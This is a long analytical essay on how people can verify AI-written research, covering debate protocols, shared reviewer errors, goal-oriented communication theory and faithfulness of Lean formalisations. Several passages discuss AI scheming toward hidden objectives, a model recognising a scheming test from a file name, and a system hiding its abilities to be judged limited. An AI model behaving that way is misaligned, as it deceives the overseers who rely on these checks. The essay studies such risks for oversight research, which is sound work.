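Debate saves work by having the judge decide one narrow question instead of the whole case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another says that a certain function returns the wrong value. They narrow the dispute until it depends on which version of a software library the company has installed, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

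Questions about research are often harder to isolate. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of a more advanced one. To answer, a person needs to know how the two models differ, and probably what other experiments have shown. A judge who sees only a description of the experiment may give a different answer than they would with the rest of the evidence.

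Factored evaluation means judging a large question by having different people each judge a part of it. William Saunders and co-authors ran early experiments on it in 2020. Bowkis and colleagues say it helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they regard it as an open question how far this is true of the hardest parts of alignment research.

Review forms with separate questions provide some indirect evidence. In *Structured peer review*, a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, reviewers of 107 manuscripts answered a list of specific questions. By the study's measure of partial agreement, they agreed 72% of the time about a manuscript's flow and structure. They agreed least about two of the questions that matter most for whether a paper is right, namely whether the data supported the conclusions (53%) and whether the statistics were appropriate and well described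 (52%). These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so they are weak evidence of whether the form helped overall.

Forscher and colleagues also found that reviewers rated the investigator more consistently than any other criterion, perhaps because they could count past grants and publications. They were much less consistent about significance. Ratings of significance were also less reliable than ratings of overall impact, and would need 17 to 21 reviewers rather than 12 to reach a reliability of 0.5.

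Some of the disagreement in the study by Pier and colleagues arose when reviewers turned their own findings into scores. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, two reviewers who listed the same number of strengths and weaknesses could give very different scores, although each reviewer was consistent from one application to the next. A fixed rule in M for turning weaknesses into a score would remove this source of disagreement, but reviewers would still disagree about which weaknesses an application has.

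### When a few answers decide the verdict

Checking judgements at random saves a verifier almost no work when a single one decides the verdict. With 200 judgements, for example, the verifier has to check 190 to have a 95% chance of including the decisive one.

In a debate, the opponent can point to the decisive judgement if it knows which one that is, but sometimes neither side knows. Suppose prover A claims that a very large number is prime. A divides the numbers that could be its smallest factor into 100 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, both provers can use a standard test to learn quickly that the claim is false. The opponent, B, then knows that A is lying about one of the ranges. But to find out which, B would have to find the factor, and a widely used encryption system depends on how hard that is. B has to guess,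 and will probably choose a range about which A is telling the truth. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Prover-estimator debate, which three of the paper's authors proposed in 2025, is meant to deal with this problem. A still divides the claim into parts, but B now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of choosing one to attack. A then picks a part and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process with that part until a person can judge what is left. If A was right about the direction of B's error, it earns a reward that increases with the size of the error.

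B can say that each of the 100 ranges has a 1% chance of containing the factor. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will almost certainly pick a range that doesn't contain it. B's estimate for that range is off by only one percentage point, so A earns almost nothing, and B defeats a false claim without finding the flaw.

But B can use the same trick against a true claim. If all 100 ranges are empty, B can still say that exactly one of them contains a factor, with a 1% chance for each. The whole claim is then certainly false in B's account, but an honest A can show only that B is off by one percentage point on any single range.

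An honest A is therefore sure to win only if its argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors that change each answer with probability at most ε change the verdict with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the verdict follows the majority. Overturning the verdict would take errors in about a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. If the errors fall on a random quarter of the favourable studies, each of those studies changes with probability 1/4 and the verdict always changes, so ρ = 4. For a claim that is true only if all 100 of its parts are true, ρ = 100, because a single error in a randomly chosen part changes each part with probability 1/100 and always changes the verdict.

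Stability matters only for completeness. If a false claim rests on an unstable argument, an honest B can still win on average, with computing power comparable to A's. However, the protocol also rejects true claims for which A can find no stable argument. The definition of stability has changed. Three of the current authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

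*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) shows how the number of debates needed to catch a false claim depends on ρ, an agreed limit on how sensitive a verdict may be to errors in the parts of a claim. In the protocol, A divides a claim into parts and says which are true. If the verdict is more sensitive than ρ allows, B points this out and A loses. Otherwise B picks a part at random, giving more weight to the parts that matter more, and A divides that part in turn. After d rounds, a person judges the single question that remains. If A's original claim was false, A loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching a false claim reliably takes roughly ρᵈ debates.

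For example, suppose A says that two thirds of 99 papers support a claim, and that two thirds of 99 judgements support each of those papers. There are 9,801 judgements in all. Since ρ is about 4 and d is 2, each debate has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a false claim, and 47 debates give a 95% chance. If the majorities are instead 50 to 49, the claim depends on 50 judgements about each of 50 papers, and a single false judgement could overturn it. B can then do no better than check all 2,500.

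Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do much better if it can only question the judge and cannot inspect the judge's reasoning. They also count the questions that an honest B must answer for itself to find the flaw, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier debate protocols, which ask a person few questions but require the provers to work through the whole procedure.

They think that a limit on sensitivity is natural, since people should distrust an argument that relies on imprecise judgements and would collapse if one of them were wrong. That seems right for a review of many studies. The limit is a more serious restriction when the claim is that a paper is conceptually sound, because one confused definition can ruin an otherwise careful paper, and people don't always agree on whether a flaw is that serious. At NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers rejected four papers that one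 committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

### Errors that reviewers share

Reviewers could all be wrong even if they are stable, answer each question sensibly on its own, and give answers so lopsided that no single one matters. Bowkis and colleagues argued in May 2026 that errors of this kind could undermine plans to hand alignment research to AI, even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

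Bowkis and colleagues imagine developers who have to decide whether to release a new AI system. The developers combine a large body of research into one estimate of the probability that the system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. This involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but human judgement is systematically flawed on others. Bowkis and colleagues think these include deciding what a test shows about a system's safety and combining pieces of evidence that may all fail together.

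Their example of the latter is a set of ten papers that each provide evidence that a system is safe, but share an assumption about how AI models behave. Suppose that developers start with a 50% probability that the system is scheming. Each paper's test always gives a reassuring result for a safe system, and does so half the time for a scheming one. If the tests are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that every test then gives a reassuring result whether or not the system is scheming. The same ten results then reduce the probability only to about 17%, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly change it.

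In this example, even if a reviewer judged each paper correctly, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of more than 100. Someone who sees one paper at a time cannot notice that all ten make the same assumption. M has to account for this shared assumption, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to do so. If M treats the papers as independent, a debate can certify the 0.1% without any error in the protocol.

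Human researchers share mistakes too. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, for which there was no good evidence. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory eventually changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects such mistakes, but developers of a dangerous AI system might release it before discovering theirs.

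They also expect AI to make the problem worse. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they may make the same errors. AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, it might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. These are good reasons to expect shared errors, but we can't infer from them how common such errors would be, or how often one would change a decision.

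One reply is to add redundancy, as Chen and colleagues suggested, by rephrasing questions and asking several people. This works well against several kinds of noise that Hesselberg and colleagues describe. Some reviewers are harsher than others, some particularly dislike one type of study, and the same person may answer differently on another day. If a verifier picks reviewers at random and asks them separately, these differences tend to cancel out.

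Redundancy helps much less when reviewers all make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer answers 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 reviewers is wrong on about 1.2% of questions. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 20%, however many reviewers there are. Rephrasing the questions helps if the wording caused the mistakes, but is unlikely to help if the reviewers learned them from the same textbook.

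After repeated review, the mistakes that remain can be harder to find on average. Suppose that, of 1,000 papers, 100 contain an ordinary mistake that each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and 10 contain a mistake that no reviewer catches. The first review leaves about 10 ordinary mistakes and all 10 of the others. The second leaves about one ordinary mistake and the same 10 others. A third review of the same kind would catch only about one more mistake.

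High agreement is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are right. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. Forscher and colleagues make a similar point about counting an applicant's publications. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI models agree with one another more than human committees do, especially when the models belong to the same family, possibly because they make the same mistakes. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than average, perhaps because they knew of more problems to disagree about. A developer who chose judges for their consistency might exclude the people most likely to notice an unusual flaw.

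Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers, but they did find one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's influence, but they allow a comparison that does not depend on the same reviewers.

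Researchers need a comparison of this kind to detect a shared error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on problems that researchers have already solved but the AI has not seen, and on tasks that are hard for non-experts to judge but easy for experts. These experiments could show how often a group of reviewers accepts a false result, and whether debate or other help reduces that rate. Such experiments would be much harder to run on judgements of importance, because there are no agreed right answers to compare them with.

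## What a user can achieve when it cannot tell whether it has succeeded

Reviewers who all make the same mistake get no sign that anything is wrong. Complexity theorists have studied a similar problem, in which someone needs help from a machine and may be unable to tell whether the help is working. Juba and Sudan (2007) came to this problem by asking, in *Universal Semantic Communication I*, whether two intelligent beings can communicate meaningfully without a common language or background. They began with a user who wants the answer to a hard computational problem from a machine whose language it doesn't know. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the theory to goals of every kind.

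### Two printers

The theory has three parties: a user that wants something done, a server that can help, and an environment, which is everything else. A goal consists of a description of how the environment can behave and a referee, a function that takes the environment's history and returns success or failure. The referee only defines success, and its output need not be reported to anyone.

A computer needs to print a stream of bits on one of two printers. Printer 0 prints each bit it receives, and printer 1 prints the opposite bit. The computer is the user, the printer is the server, and the referee compares the printed bits with the intended ones. If the computer is told which printer it has, it can succeed by sending the bits unchanged to printer 0 or flipped to printer 1. Without that information or any feedback on what was printed, no strategy works with both printers, because any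 bit that makes one print a 1 makes the other print a 0.

Now suppose the environment also reports whether the last bit came out right. The computer can send its bits unchanged at first and start flipping them if the environment reports a failure, so it gets at most a few bits wrong.

Goldreich and colleagues call a server helpful if some user strategy achieves the goal with it, whatever state the server starts in. Both printers are helpful in this sense, even to a computer that hasn't worked out how to use them. In the first case, the computer lacked sensing, the ability to tell from what it can observe whether it is achieving its goal.

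A sensing function reports progress or failure to the user, and it needs to be both safe and viable. It is safe if a user who is failing eventually gets a report of failure. It is viable if the reports of failure eventually stop when the user follows a suitable strategy with a suitable server. A sensor that always reports success is viable but unsafe, as Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* points out, and one that always reports failure is safe but not viable.

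A safe sensor may miss some successes. In one of Juba's examples, a user directs a robot that moves goods around a warehouse, but the user's sensors have no view of the delivery point, so the user may miss a successful delivery. This is acceptable if the user can act to get a signal, such as by clearing the line of sight or having another robot confirm the delivery.

### Trying every interpretation

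A user with good enough sensing can succeed with a helpful server it knows nothing about. It lists all possible strategies, which amounts to listing all interpretations of the server's messages, and starts with the first. After a grace period, in which the server can recover from any earlier confusion, the user keeps its strategy until it senses a failure, then moves to the next one. Safety ensures that the user eventually abandons every strategy that doesn't work, and viability ensures that it stays with a good one once it reaches it. Goldreich and colleagues call this a universal strategy because it works with every server in a class.

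The search can be extremely slow. Suppose every server ignores the user until a message starts with the right 40-bit password, and each server has a different one. All these servers are helpful, since somebody who knew the password could use them. But there are about a trillion passwords, so a user who doesn't know the right one needs about half a trillion attempts on average. Goldreich and colleagues proved that no universal strategy can avoid exponential slowdowns of this kind when the class includes such servers. They regard their strategies as proofs of what is feasible and advise against building them. A user who knows more about the server may be able to search much faster, for instance if the server's designers expected users like this one.

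### Getting answers to hard problems

Juba and Sudan showed that their original user, which can toss coins but has only polynomial time, can still get help with PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. A single user strategy gets correct answers from every server that is helpful for such a problem.

The user checks the server's answers with Shamir's interactive proof. It acts as the verifier and uses the server to work out what an honest prover would send. A computer with polynomial memory can find the honest prover's next message, so the user can break that task into questions of the kind the server answers. If a misinterpretation leads to a wrong answer, the proof of that answer almost certainly fails, and the user tries another interpretation. According to the lecture slides *Semantic Communication* (2009), even if the server isn't helpful, the user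 returns either the correct answer or a question mark.

A user needs protection against unhelpful servers even if it will only meet helpful ones. Suppose a malicious server could get a wrong answer past the user's check in a conversation where the user's longest message had 100 characters. Somebody could then build a second server that copies the malicious one whenever a message has 100 characters or fewer, but helps anyone who puts 101 extra characters in front of every message. The second server is helpful because some user could adopt this habit, but a user who sends the same short messages as before still gets the wrong answer.

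*Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) proves that a check that is safe with every helpful server in a class must be safe with every server in that class, provided that the class includes enough variants of each server and success doesn't depend on the server's inner workings. Goldreich and colleagues proved a version for endless interaction.

This result also limits which problems the user can get help with. Since the check must work whatever the server sends, a computer with polynomial memory could go through the possible conversations, find which answer the check is likely to accept, and solve the problem without a server. So no user can get reliable answers to a problem outside PSPACE from every server that could help with it. For any problem in PSPACE, help is possible if the server can solve PSPACE-complete problems.

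### When sensing is necessary

Whether the user needs sensing depends on whether it ever has to stop. In a one-shot goal, the user must eventually stop, and the referee judges the state of the environment when the user stops. Suppose a strategy reliably achieves such a goal with every server in some class. The user almost never stops before it has succeeded, so "the user has stopped" is a safe and viable signal of success. Sensing is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for one-shot goals. The signal also can't be late, because the user needs it before stopping.

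In endless interaction, the user faces one task after another, and it achieves its goal if only finitely many of them fail. Sensing is still sufficient, but Goldreich and colleagues found goals that a user can achieve without any feedback. In a printing version of their example, each task is to print a new page, and it succeeds if the right page comes out at some point, whatever else comes out. The user tries the first format on its list for the first page, the first two formats for the second page, and so on. If the printer needs the seventh format, the first six tasks may fail, but every later one succeeds.

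The user never learns which format works or when its failures ended. By the hundredth task, it sends each page in 100 formats, and 99 of the results may be rubbish. The strategy works only because the referee ignores the rubbish. If a wrong page made the task fail, the user would be no better off than the computer that has two possible printers and cannot see the page.

### What the user wants and what it can check

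The 2008 paper distinguishes what a user wants, which it calls a meta-goal, from what the user can check. A meta-goal is a predicate that can depend on the state of the environment, including facts the user never observes. It can't depend on the user's inner workings, because the user has to be free to change those while it searches for a way to succeed.

A syntactic goal consists of a list of strategies to try and a check that the user can carry out. The check can use everything on the user's side of the conversation, but not the server's inner workings. If the check passes, the user must have achieved the meta-goal, except with negligible probability, but the check may also reject some successes.

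Some meta-goals have no useful syntactic goal. Suppose a server secretly tosses a coin and the user wants to name the result. Success is well defined, but if the server gives no hint, the user can only guess, and it can't determine from anything it observes whether it guessed right.

Juba and Sudan's main theorem is that a goal is universally achievable, meaning one strategy works with every server in a class, if and only if a sufficient verifiable goal exists. The verifiable goal must be syntactic, and every server in the class must be able to help some listed strategy pass its check. The theorem covers users that eventually stop and holds for the usual classes of efficient strategies. If such a verifiable goal exists, the user tries its listed strategies until the check passes. Conversely, if one strategy works with every server, the check confirms that this strategy ran to completion.

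The word "sufficient" matters because a check can be too strict for the available servers. For example, a user looking for new theorems might demand a proof of every claim, but a server that knows many true theorems may be unable or unwilling to prove them.

Juba and Sudan came closest to judging research when they considered a user who wants to learn something "interesting", such as the proof of a deep theorem. They modelled this as a theorem whose proof is hard to find. The user states the theorem, then obtains a proof and checks it. It also runs a program that is good at finding easy proofs. The theorem passes if the proof is correct and the program can't find one from what the user knew when it stated the theorem.

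This is a reasonable check for difficulty but a poor one for interest. A server could multiply two very large primes and offer the theorem that the product has a prime factor ending in 7, with the factor as its proof. If factoring such numbers is as hard as most cryptographers assume, the theorem passes, although hardly anyone would find it interesting. The main theorem doesn't narrow this specification gap between "hard to prove" and "interesting", because the meta-goal was already about difficulty.

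### Reviewers as users

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan did not apply their theory to reviewing research, so any conclusion about reviewers is an inference from it. In the natural comparison, the reviewer is the user, an AI system that writes papers is the server, and the environment includes whatever other researchers later do with the papers.

A referee can judge whether a paper is fruitful once people agree on what later work counts and how long to wait. But a reviewer who has to accept or reject the paper this year faces a one-shot goal, and the referee's verdict may be 15 years away. Early reactions are not a safe signal, since some papers that everybody admires lead nowhere. Without a safe signal, no way of reviewing can guarantee correct verdicts with every AI system that could in principle help.

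A journal that reviews papers indefinitely can learn from verdicts that arrive late. Goldreich and colleagues point out that when feedback takes a long time, a simple universal strategy may make about as many errors as the delay allows. Suppose a journal accepts 200 papers a year and learns after 15 years whether each was fruitful. It will have accepted 3,000 papers by its first standard before the first verdict arrives. If that standard and the next two are bad, and the journal waits for a verdict on each before replacing it, it will need 45 years to reach the fourth. The journal could still achieve the goal of making only finitely many mistakes, but that guarantee would be of little practical use to most editors.

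A funder might manage without feedback if its goal were as forgiving as the printing example. It could support one project of every kind it can think of, add new kinds each year, and count a year as a success if at least one project turns out fruitful. This is a sensible reason to fund a variety of research when nobody can predict what will work. But this strategy needs a growing budget, and it doesn't identify which projects are fruitful, which a reviewer has to decide.

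A reviewer who is still deciding what importance means has no referee, and the theory can't supply one. Goldreich and colleagues stress that their framework doesn't favour any particular goal or measure of success, and leave that choice to whoever uses it. The theorems apply only once there is a goal, so they don't show that judging importance is impossible.

The reviewer could create a goal by choosing a referee (a rule that decides what counts as success), such as one weighting of accuracy, simplicity and scope. Sensing whether the goal has been met might then be easy, if all three can be measured from the paper, but other people could still reject the weighting.

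In the theory, the user can change its strategy as often as it likes, but the referee stays the same, so every strategy is judged by the same standard. When mathematicians revised the meaning of "polyhedron", they changed the referee as well. If the referee can change, a report of failure can mean either that the work is bad or that the standard is, and the universal strategy has no rule for deciding which to replace.

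People can sometimes redesign a task so that it provides feedback. Juba considered devices that must keep working when a computer network changes the format of its data packets. The basic internet protocol never confirms that a packet has arrived or that a device has decoded it correctly, so it provides no sensing. Juba therefore assumed that a second protocol, which does send acknowledgements, runs on top of the first, and he added tags that expose wrongly decoded messages. This worked because he could consider only fairly simple changes of format.

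Reviewers could likewise ask an AI system for predictions that they can test within a year. The tests would give them sensing for the predictions, but not for a paper's fruitfulness unless they had good evidence that papers with successful early predictions go on to be fruitful.

### Servers that may not want to help

The inference could fail because the theorems are about misunderstanding, which is probably not the main difficulty with AI-written research. A reviewer and an AI system can both use English, so the reviewer doesn't have to search through a trillion languages or passwords. The theorems also assume that the servers are helpful, but people who worry about AI-written research often fear that the system has aims of its own.

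If a reviewer's check is safe against wrong answers from every server, it is safe with untrusted servers, including one that is trying to deceive the reviewer. Any check that is safe with a sufficiently varied class of helpful servers must be safe with every server anyway.

The guarantee of success does not extend to a hostile server, which can refuse to answer or never provide anything that passes the check. The user may then search forever or give up without an answer. Goldreich and colleagues also studied parties that each have their own goal. Their result still requires the other party to behave in a way that some strategy could use, and a server whose goal conflicts with the user's may not behave that way.

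The negative result shows that without a safe signal, a reviewer can't succeed with every server in a broad class. The reviewer may still succeed with the particular AI system they are using. If every system in a narrower class is known to give honest and competent advice in plain English, the reviewer can succeed by accepting the advice, and a sensor that always reports success is safe for that class. The guarantee then comes entirely from what people know about the systems, rather than from the reviewer's check.

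Juba and Sudan's test of computational ability relies on such an assumption. The test is meant to tell a user whether a server is a small, fast program or something more capable. This is impossible in general, because a capable server can behave exactly like a limited one. Juba and Sudan made it possible by assuming that every server is either limited or both capable and willing to show it. The user can then set a problem that no sufficiently small and fast server could solve, and conclude that the server is limited if no suitable way of questioning it produces the right answers. An AI system that hides its abilities would violate the assumption, and the user would wrongly classify it as limited.

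Control over the server also helps. Goldreich and colleagues showed that users who can reset servers to their initial state can get help with some problems that are probably outside PSPACE. After a reset, a server can't adjust its answers based on earlier questions, which is also why rewinding an AI system protects a verifier. Developers can reset AI systems, so this advantage is realistic. Resetting lets a user check answers to harder problems, but each of those problems still has a referee that somebody defined beforehand.

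## Translating an informal claim into a formal statement

Researchers can give a claim a fixed test of correctness by writing it in a formal language and having a machine check a proof of it. This takes four steps:

1. Someone makes a claim in ordinary language, such as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum".
2. A person or an AI system translates it into a formal statement.
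3. A person or an AI system writes a formal proof of that statement.
4. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every line of the proof.

Checking a formal proof is about as certain as anything in research. The check evaluates a predicate R(x, w), where x is the formal statement, w is the proof, and R holds if each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof assistant could contain a bug, but McCarthy (1989) pointed out in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that it is worth putting a lot of human effort into verifying a single checker that many people use.

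No predicate can check whether the translation is faithful, because a rule can compare two formal statements but can't compare a formal statement with what somebody had in mind. People have to read both versions and judge whether they mean the same thing. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how easily a translation can go wrong, using the claim that a continuous real-valued function on a compact set has a maximum. The empty set is compact, but a function on it has no maximum because the set has no points. A Lean version that leaves out "nonempty" is therefore false, although the textbook theorem is true.

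People would probably notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A translation that is easier to prove than the original is more dangerous, because Lean accepts the proof and nothing looks wrong. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a phrase presupposes that for some n, the equation x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, since x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the translation uses a Lean function that returns the smallest member of a set, or 0 if the set is empty, so the proof succeeds even though the original phrase refers to nothing.

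### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about sums of powers. Choose some different whole numbers, each at least 3, and list the powers of each one. For 3, 4 and 7 the lists are:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

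The question is whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. Erdős asked whether this holds whenever the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each chosen number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a library of formal conjectures, gives two versions of the problem. In the version that Aristotle proved, the lists of powers start with 1. In the version that Erdős and three co-authors posed in 1996, the lists leave out 1 and possibly some of the next powers, and the chosen numbers must have no factor common to all of them.

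Including the 1s makes the problem easy. Suppose we go through all the entries in increasing order, and the next one is m. For each d, the powers of d that have already appeared add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the next power of d. Since D is at least m, this sum is at least (m − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the sums for all the lists total at least m − 1. Each entry therefore exceeds the total of the earlier ones by at most 1, and by Brown's criterion every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries. If each list starts with d instead of 1, the total can fall short of m − 1 by as much as the number of lists, and the argument fails.

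In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion among Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) announced the proof on 30 November and asked whether it was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew Erdős's problems first had to confirm that the statement was right. About three hours after the announcement, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, wrote that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source, but that there were two versions of the question and the AI had solved the easier one.

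Erdős may not have meant the harder version. He posed the easier one by itself in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. Bloom thought Erdős might have had the 1996 problem in mind and written it down wrongly, but called this pure speculation. Terence Tao was more definite, writing in a remark quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion.

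If Tao is right, the mistake was in the 1997 collections. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, believed that his Lean statement was faithful to the website, and nobody in the discussion showed otherwise. A reviewer who compared only those two texts could have approved the translation, since noticing the problem required knowledge of the 1996 paper.

Misreadings also occur without a formal language. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports running an AI agent, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language, on 700 problems that the Erdős problems website listed as open. Of the 200 answers that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 solved the problem Erdős had intended. Often nobody had told the agent which definitions the website used. For problem 75, the website had copied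 Erdős accurately, but his own formulation was flawed. Feng and colleagues note that formal verification can't help with such difficulties.

Epoch AI, a research group, built a benchmark of 68 open conjectures. For 17 problems that had no Lean statement, an AI pipeline drafted one and Bloom read it to confirm that it matched the original. The proofs don't need a human reader because a proof checker accepts or rejects them.

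### How often translation changes the meaning

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (*Beyond Compilation*, 2026) had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled, meaning Lean recognised it as a well-formed statement, and two language models each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. To test this rule, they had three people judge a separate set of 59 cases, and the rule agreed with the majority on 54.

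The most successful of the eight was an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read its error messages. Of its 227 translations, 198 compiled, and 131 of those passed the rule. Three reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but failed the rule, and at least two of them found real errors in 54. So at least 24% of the agent's translations compiled but had the wrong meaning. In a smaller pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of translations changed the meaning.

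One of the agent's errors was in translating the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes every matrix in the set has an inverse, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets all the conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. The three expert reviewers saw both versions and gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, which suggests that even experts can miss a library's convention. One of the AI judges also gave it 10.

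Error messages made the agent much better at producing valid Lean, but also led to more mistranslations. An agent that keeps rewriting a statement until the errors disappear may end up with a different theorem. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed the rule. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76.

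Newer models do much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each had one attempt without tools, and GPT-5.2 accepted their translations of 83% of the statements. Two AI models reviewed the 54 rejected translations and classified only 4 as real errors. But nobody reviewed the accepted translations. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may also have seen the statements in training, because the textbooks are public.

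As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's warnings will be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 translations are wrong, and the judge misclassifies 10% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It flags 9 wrong translations and 99 right ones. Someone who reads all 108 will find 9 errors and miss one. That is far less work than reading all 1,000, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular translation is right.

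Lean can help by proving that two translations of the same claim are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tested 183 pairs of translations that had passed their rule. An automatic search proved equivalence for 113 pairs and was inconclusive for the other 70. A proof of equivalence is weaker evidence that the translations are correct if both translators might have made the same mistake.

Translation errors matter more when later work builds on them. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a project to translate a large body of mathematics into Lean, working towards the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof. The paper identifies preserving meaning as the main difficulty. An AI reviewer in the project has a checklist of common errors, such as moving part of a theorem's conclusion into its assumptions, which can make the theorem much easier to prove.

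### The older dispute over program verification

Computer scientists had argued about this kind of translation for decades. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, would never give people the confidence they get from mathematics. They reasoned that mathematicians trust a theorem because others have read it, used it and connected it to their own work, and that nobody would do that with thousands of lines of tedious logic about a payroll program.

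They also objected on logical grounds that the step from what people require of a program to the program itself must be informal, because the requirements are informal and the program is formal. Moreover, a specification provides an independent check only if it is written separately from the program, and in practice people keep changing each to fit the other.

They thought fully automatic verification was out of the question, but AI systems now write long proofs that a machine can check and nobody needs to read. Their point about the informal step doesn't depend on who writes the proof, and the Erdős case is a good example of it.

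*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives a simple example. A programmer wants to split a number C into two factors, and specifies that the program must produce A and B with A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, runs it on 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. If a new specification rules out 1 as a factor, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith thought that computer scientists should call this a proof of "relative consistency" between two formal descriptions rather than a proof of correctness.

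Smith worried more that both descriptions rely on a simplified model of the world. In October 1960 an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar signals bounced off the rising moon. The designers hadn't allowed for the moon, so a proof that the program met their specification would probably not have revealed the problem. Smith also described a contract for a refrigerator that specified its temperature, power use, cost and volume but did not rule out a cold plastic bag. Wentworth could not write a test for the best refrigerator, and Smith's example suggests that even a complete test for an acceptable one is hard to write.

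James Fetzer's *Program verification* (1988) criticized a different step. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a physical machine, which might behave unexpectedly. Ten researchers replied with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), in *Communications of the ACM*, which had published his article. They wrote that their field had never aimed at an absolute guarantee and that Fetzer had attacked a parody of it.

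Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, defended verification more calmly by treating it as applied mathematics. The theorem is about a model of the computer, and usually nobody can prove that the model fits the real computer. But people can have good reasons to think it does, especially since they built the computer and know how it works. This seems a good answer to Fetzer. It is less reassuring about whether a formal statement captures what people intended, because people don't design their intentions and often find out what they wanted only after getting something else.

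Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, briefly refuted the claim that verification is impossible. One line of logic proves that any program meets a specification logically equivalent to "true". He is right, but his example also shows that readers may learn nothing from the word "verified" until they read the specification.

The two sides were closer on this point than their tone suggested. McCarthy, who defended verification, conceded that a formal specification might not describe what the customer wanted, and recommended redundant specifications as a partial remedy. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, wrote in a later column that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models" (quoted in a blog post by egdaylight).

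### Formalising a claim about honesty

McCarthy distinguished two kinds of specification for a program that directs planes at an airport. The first concerns the program's inputs and outputs, for example that it clears a plane to land only after the previous plane has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. The second requires that planes land safely, which also depends on radios, pilots and other aircraft, so proving it requires a mathematical theory of how all of these behave.

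The same distinction applies to the claim that a certain training method makes an AI model honest. A formal version about the model's inputs and outputs might be that, for a model M trained by this method and a random question x from a collection D,

Pr[A(M, x) contradicts B(M, x)] ≤ 0.001.

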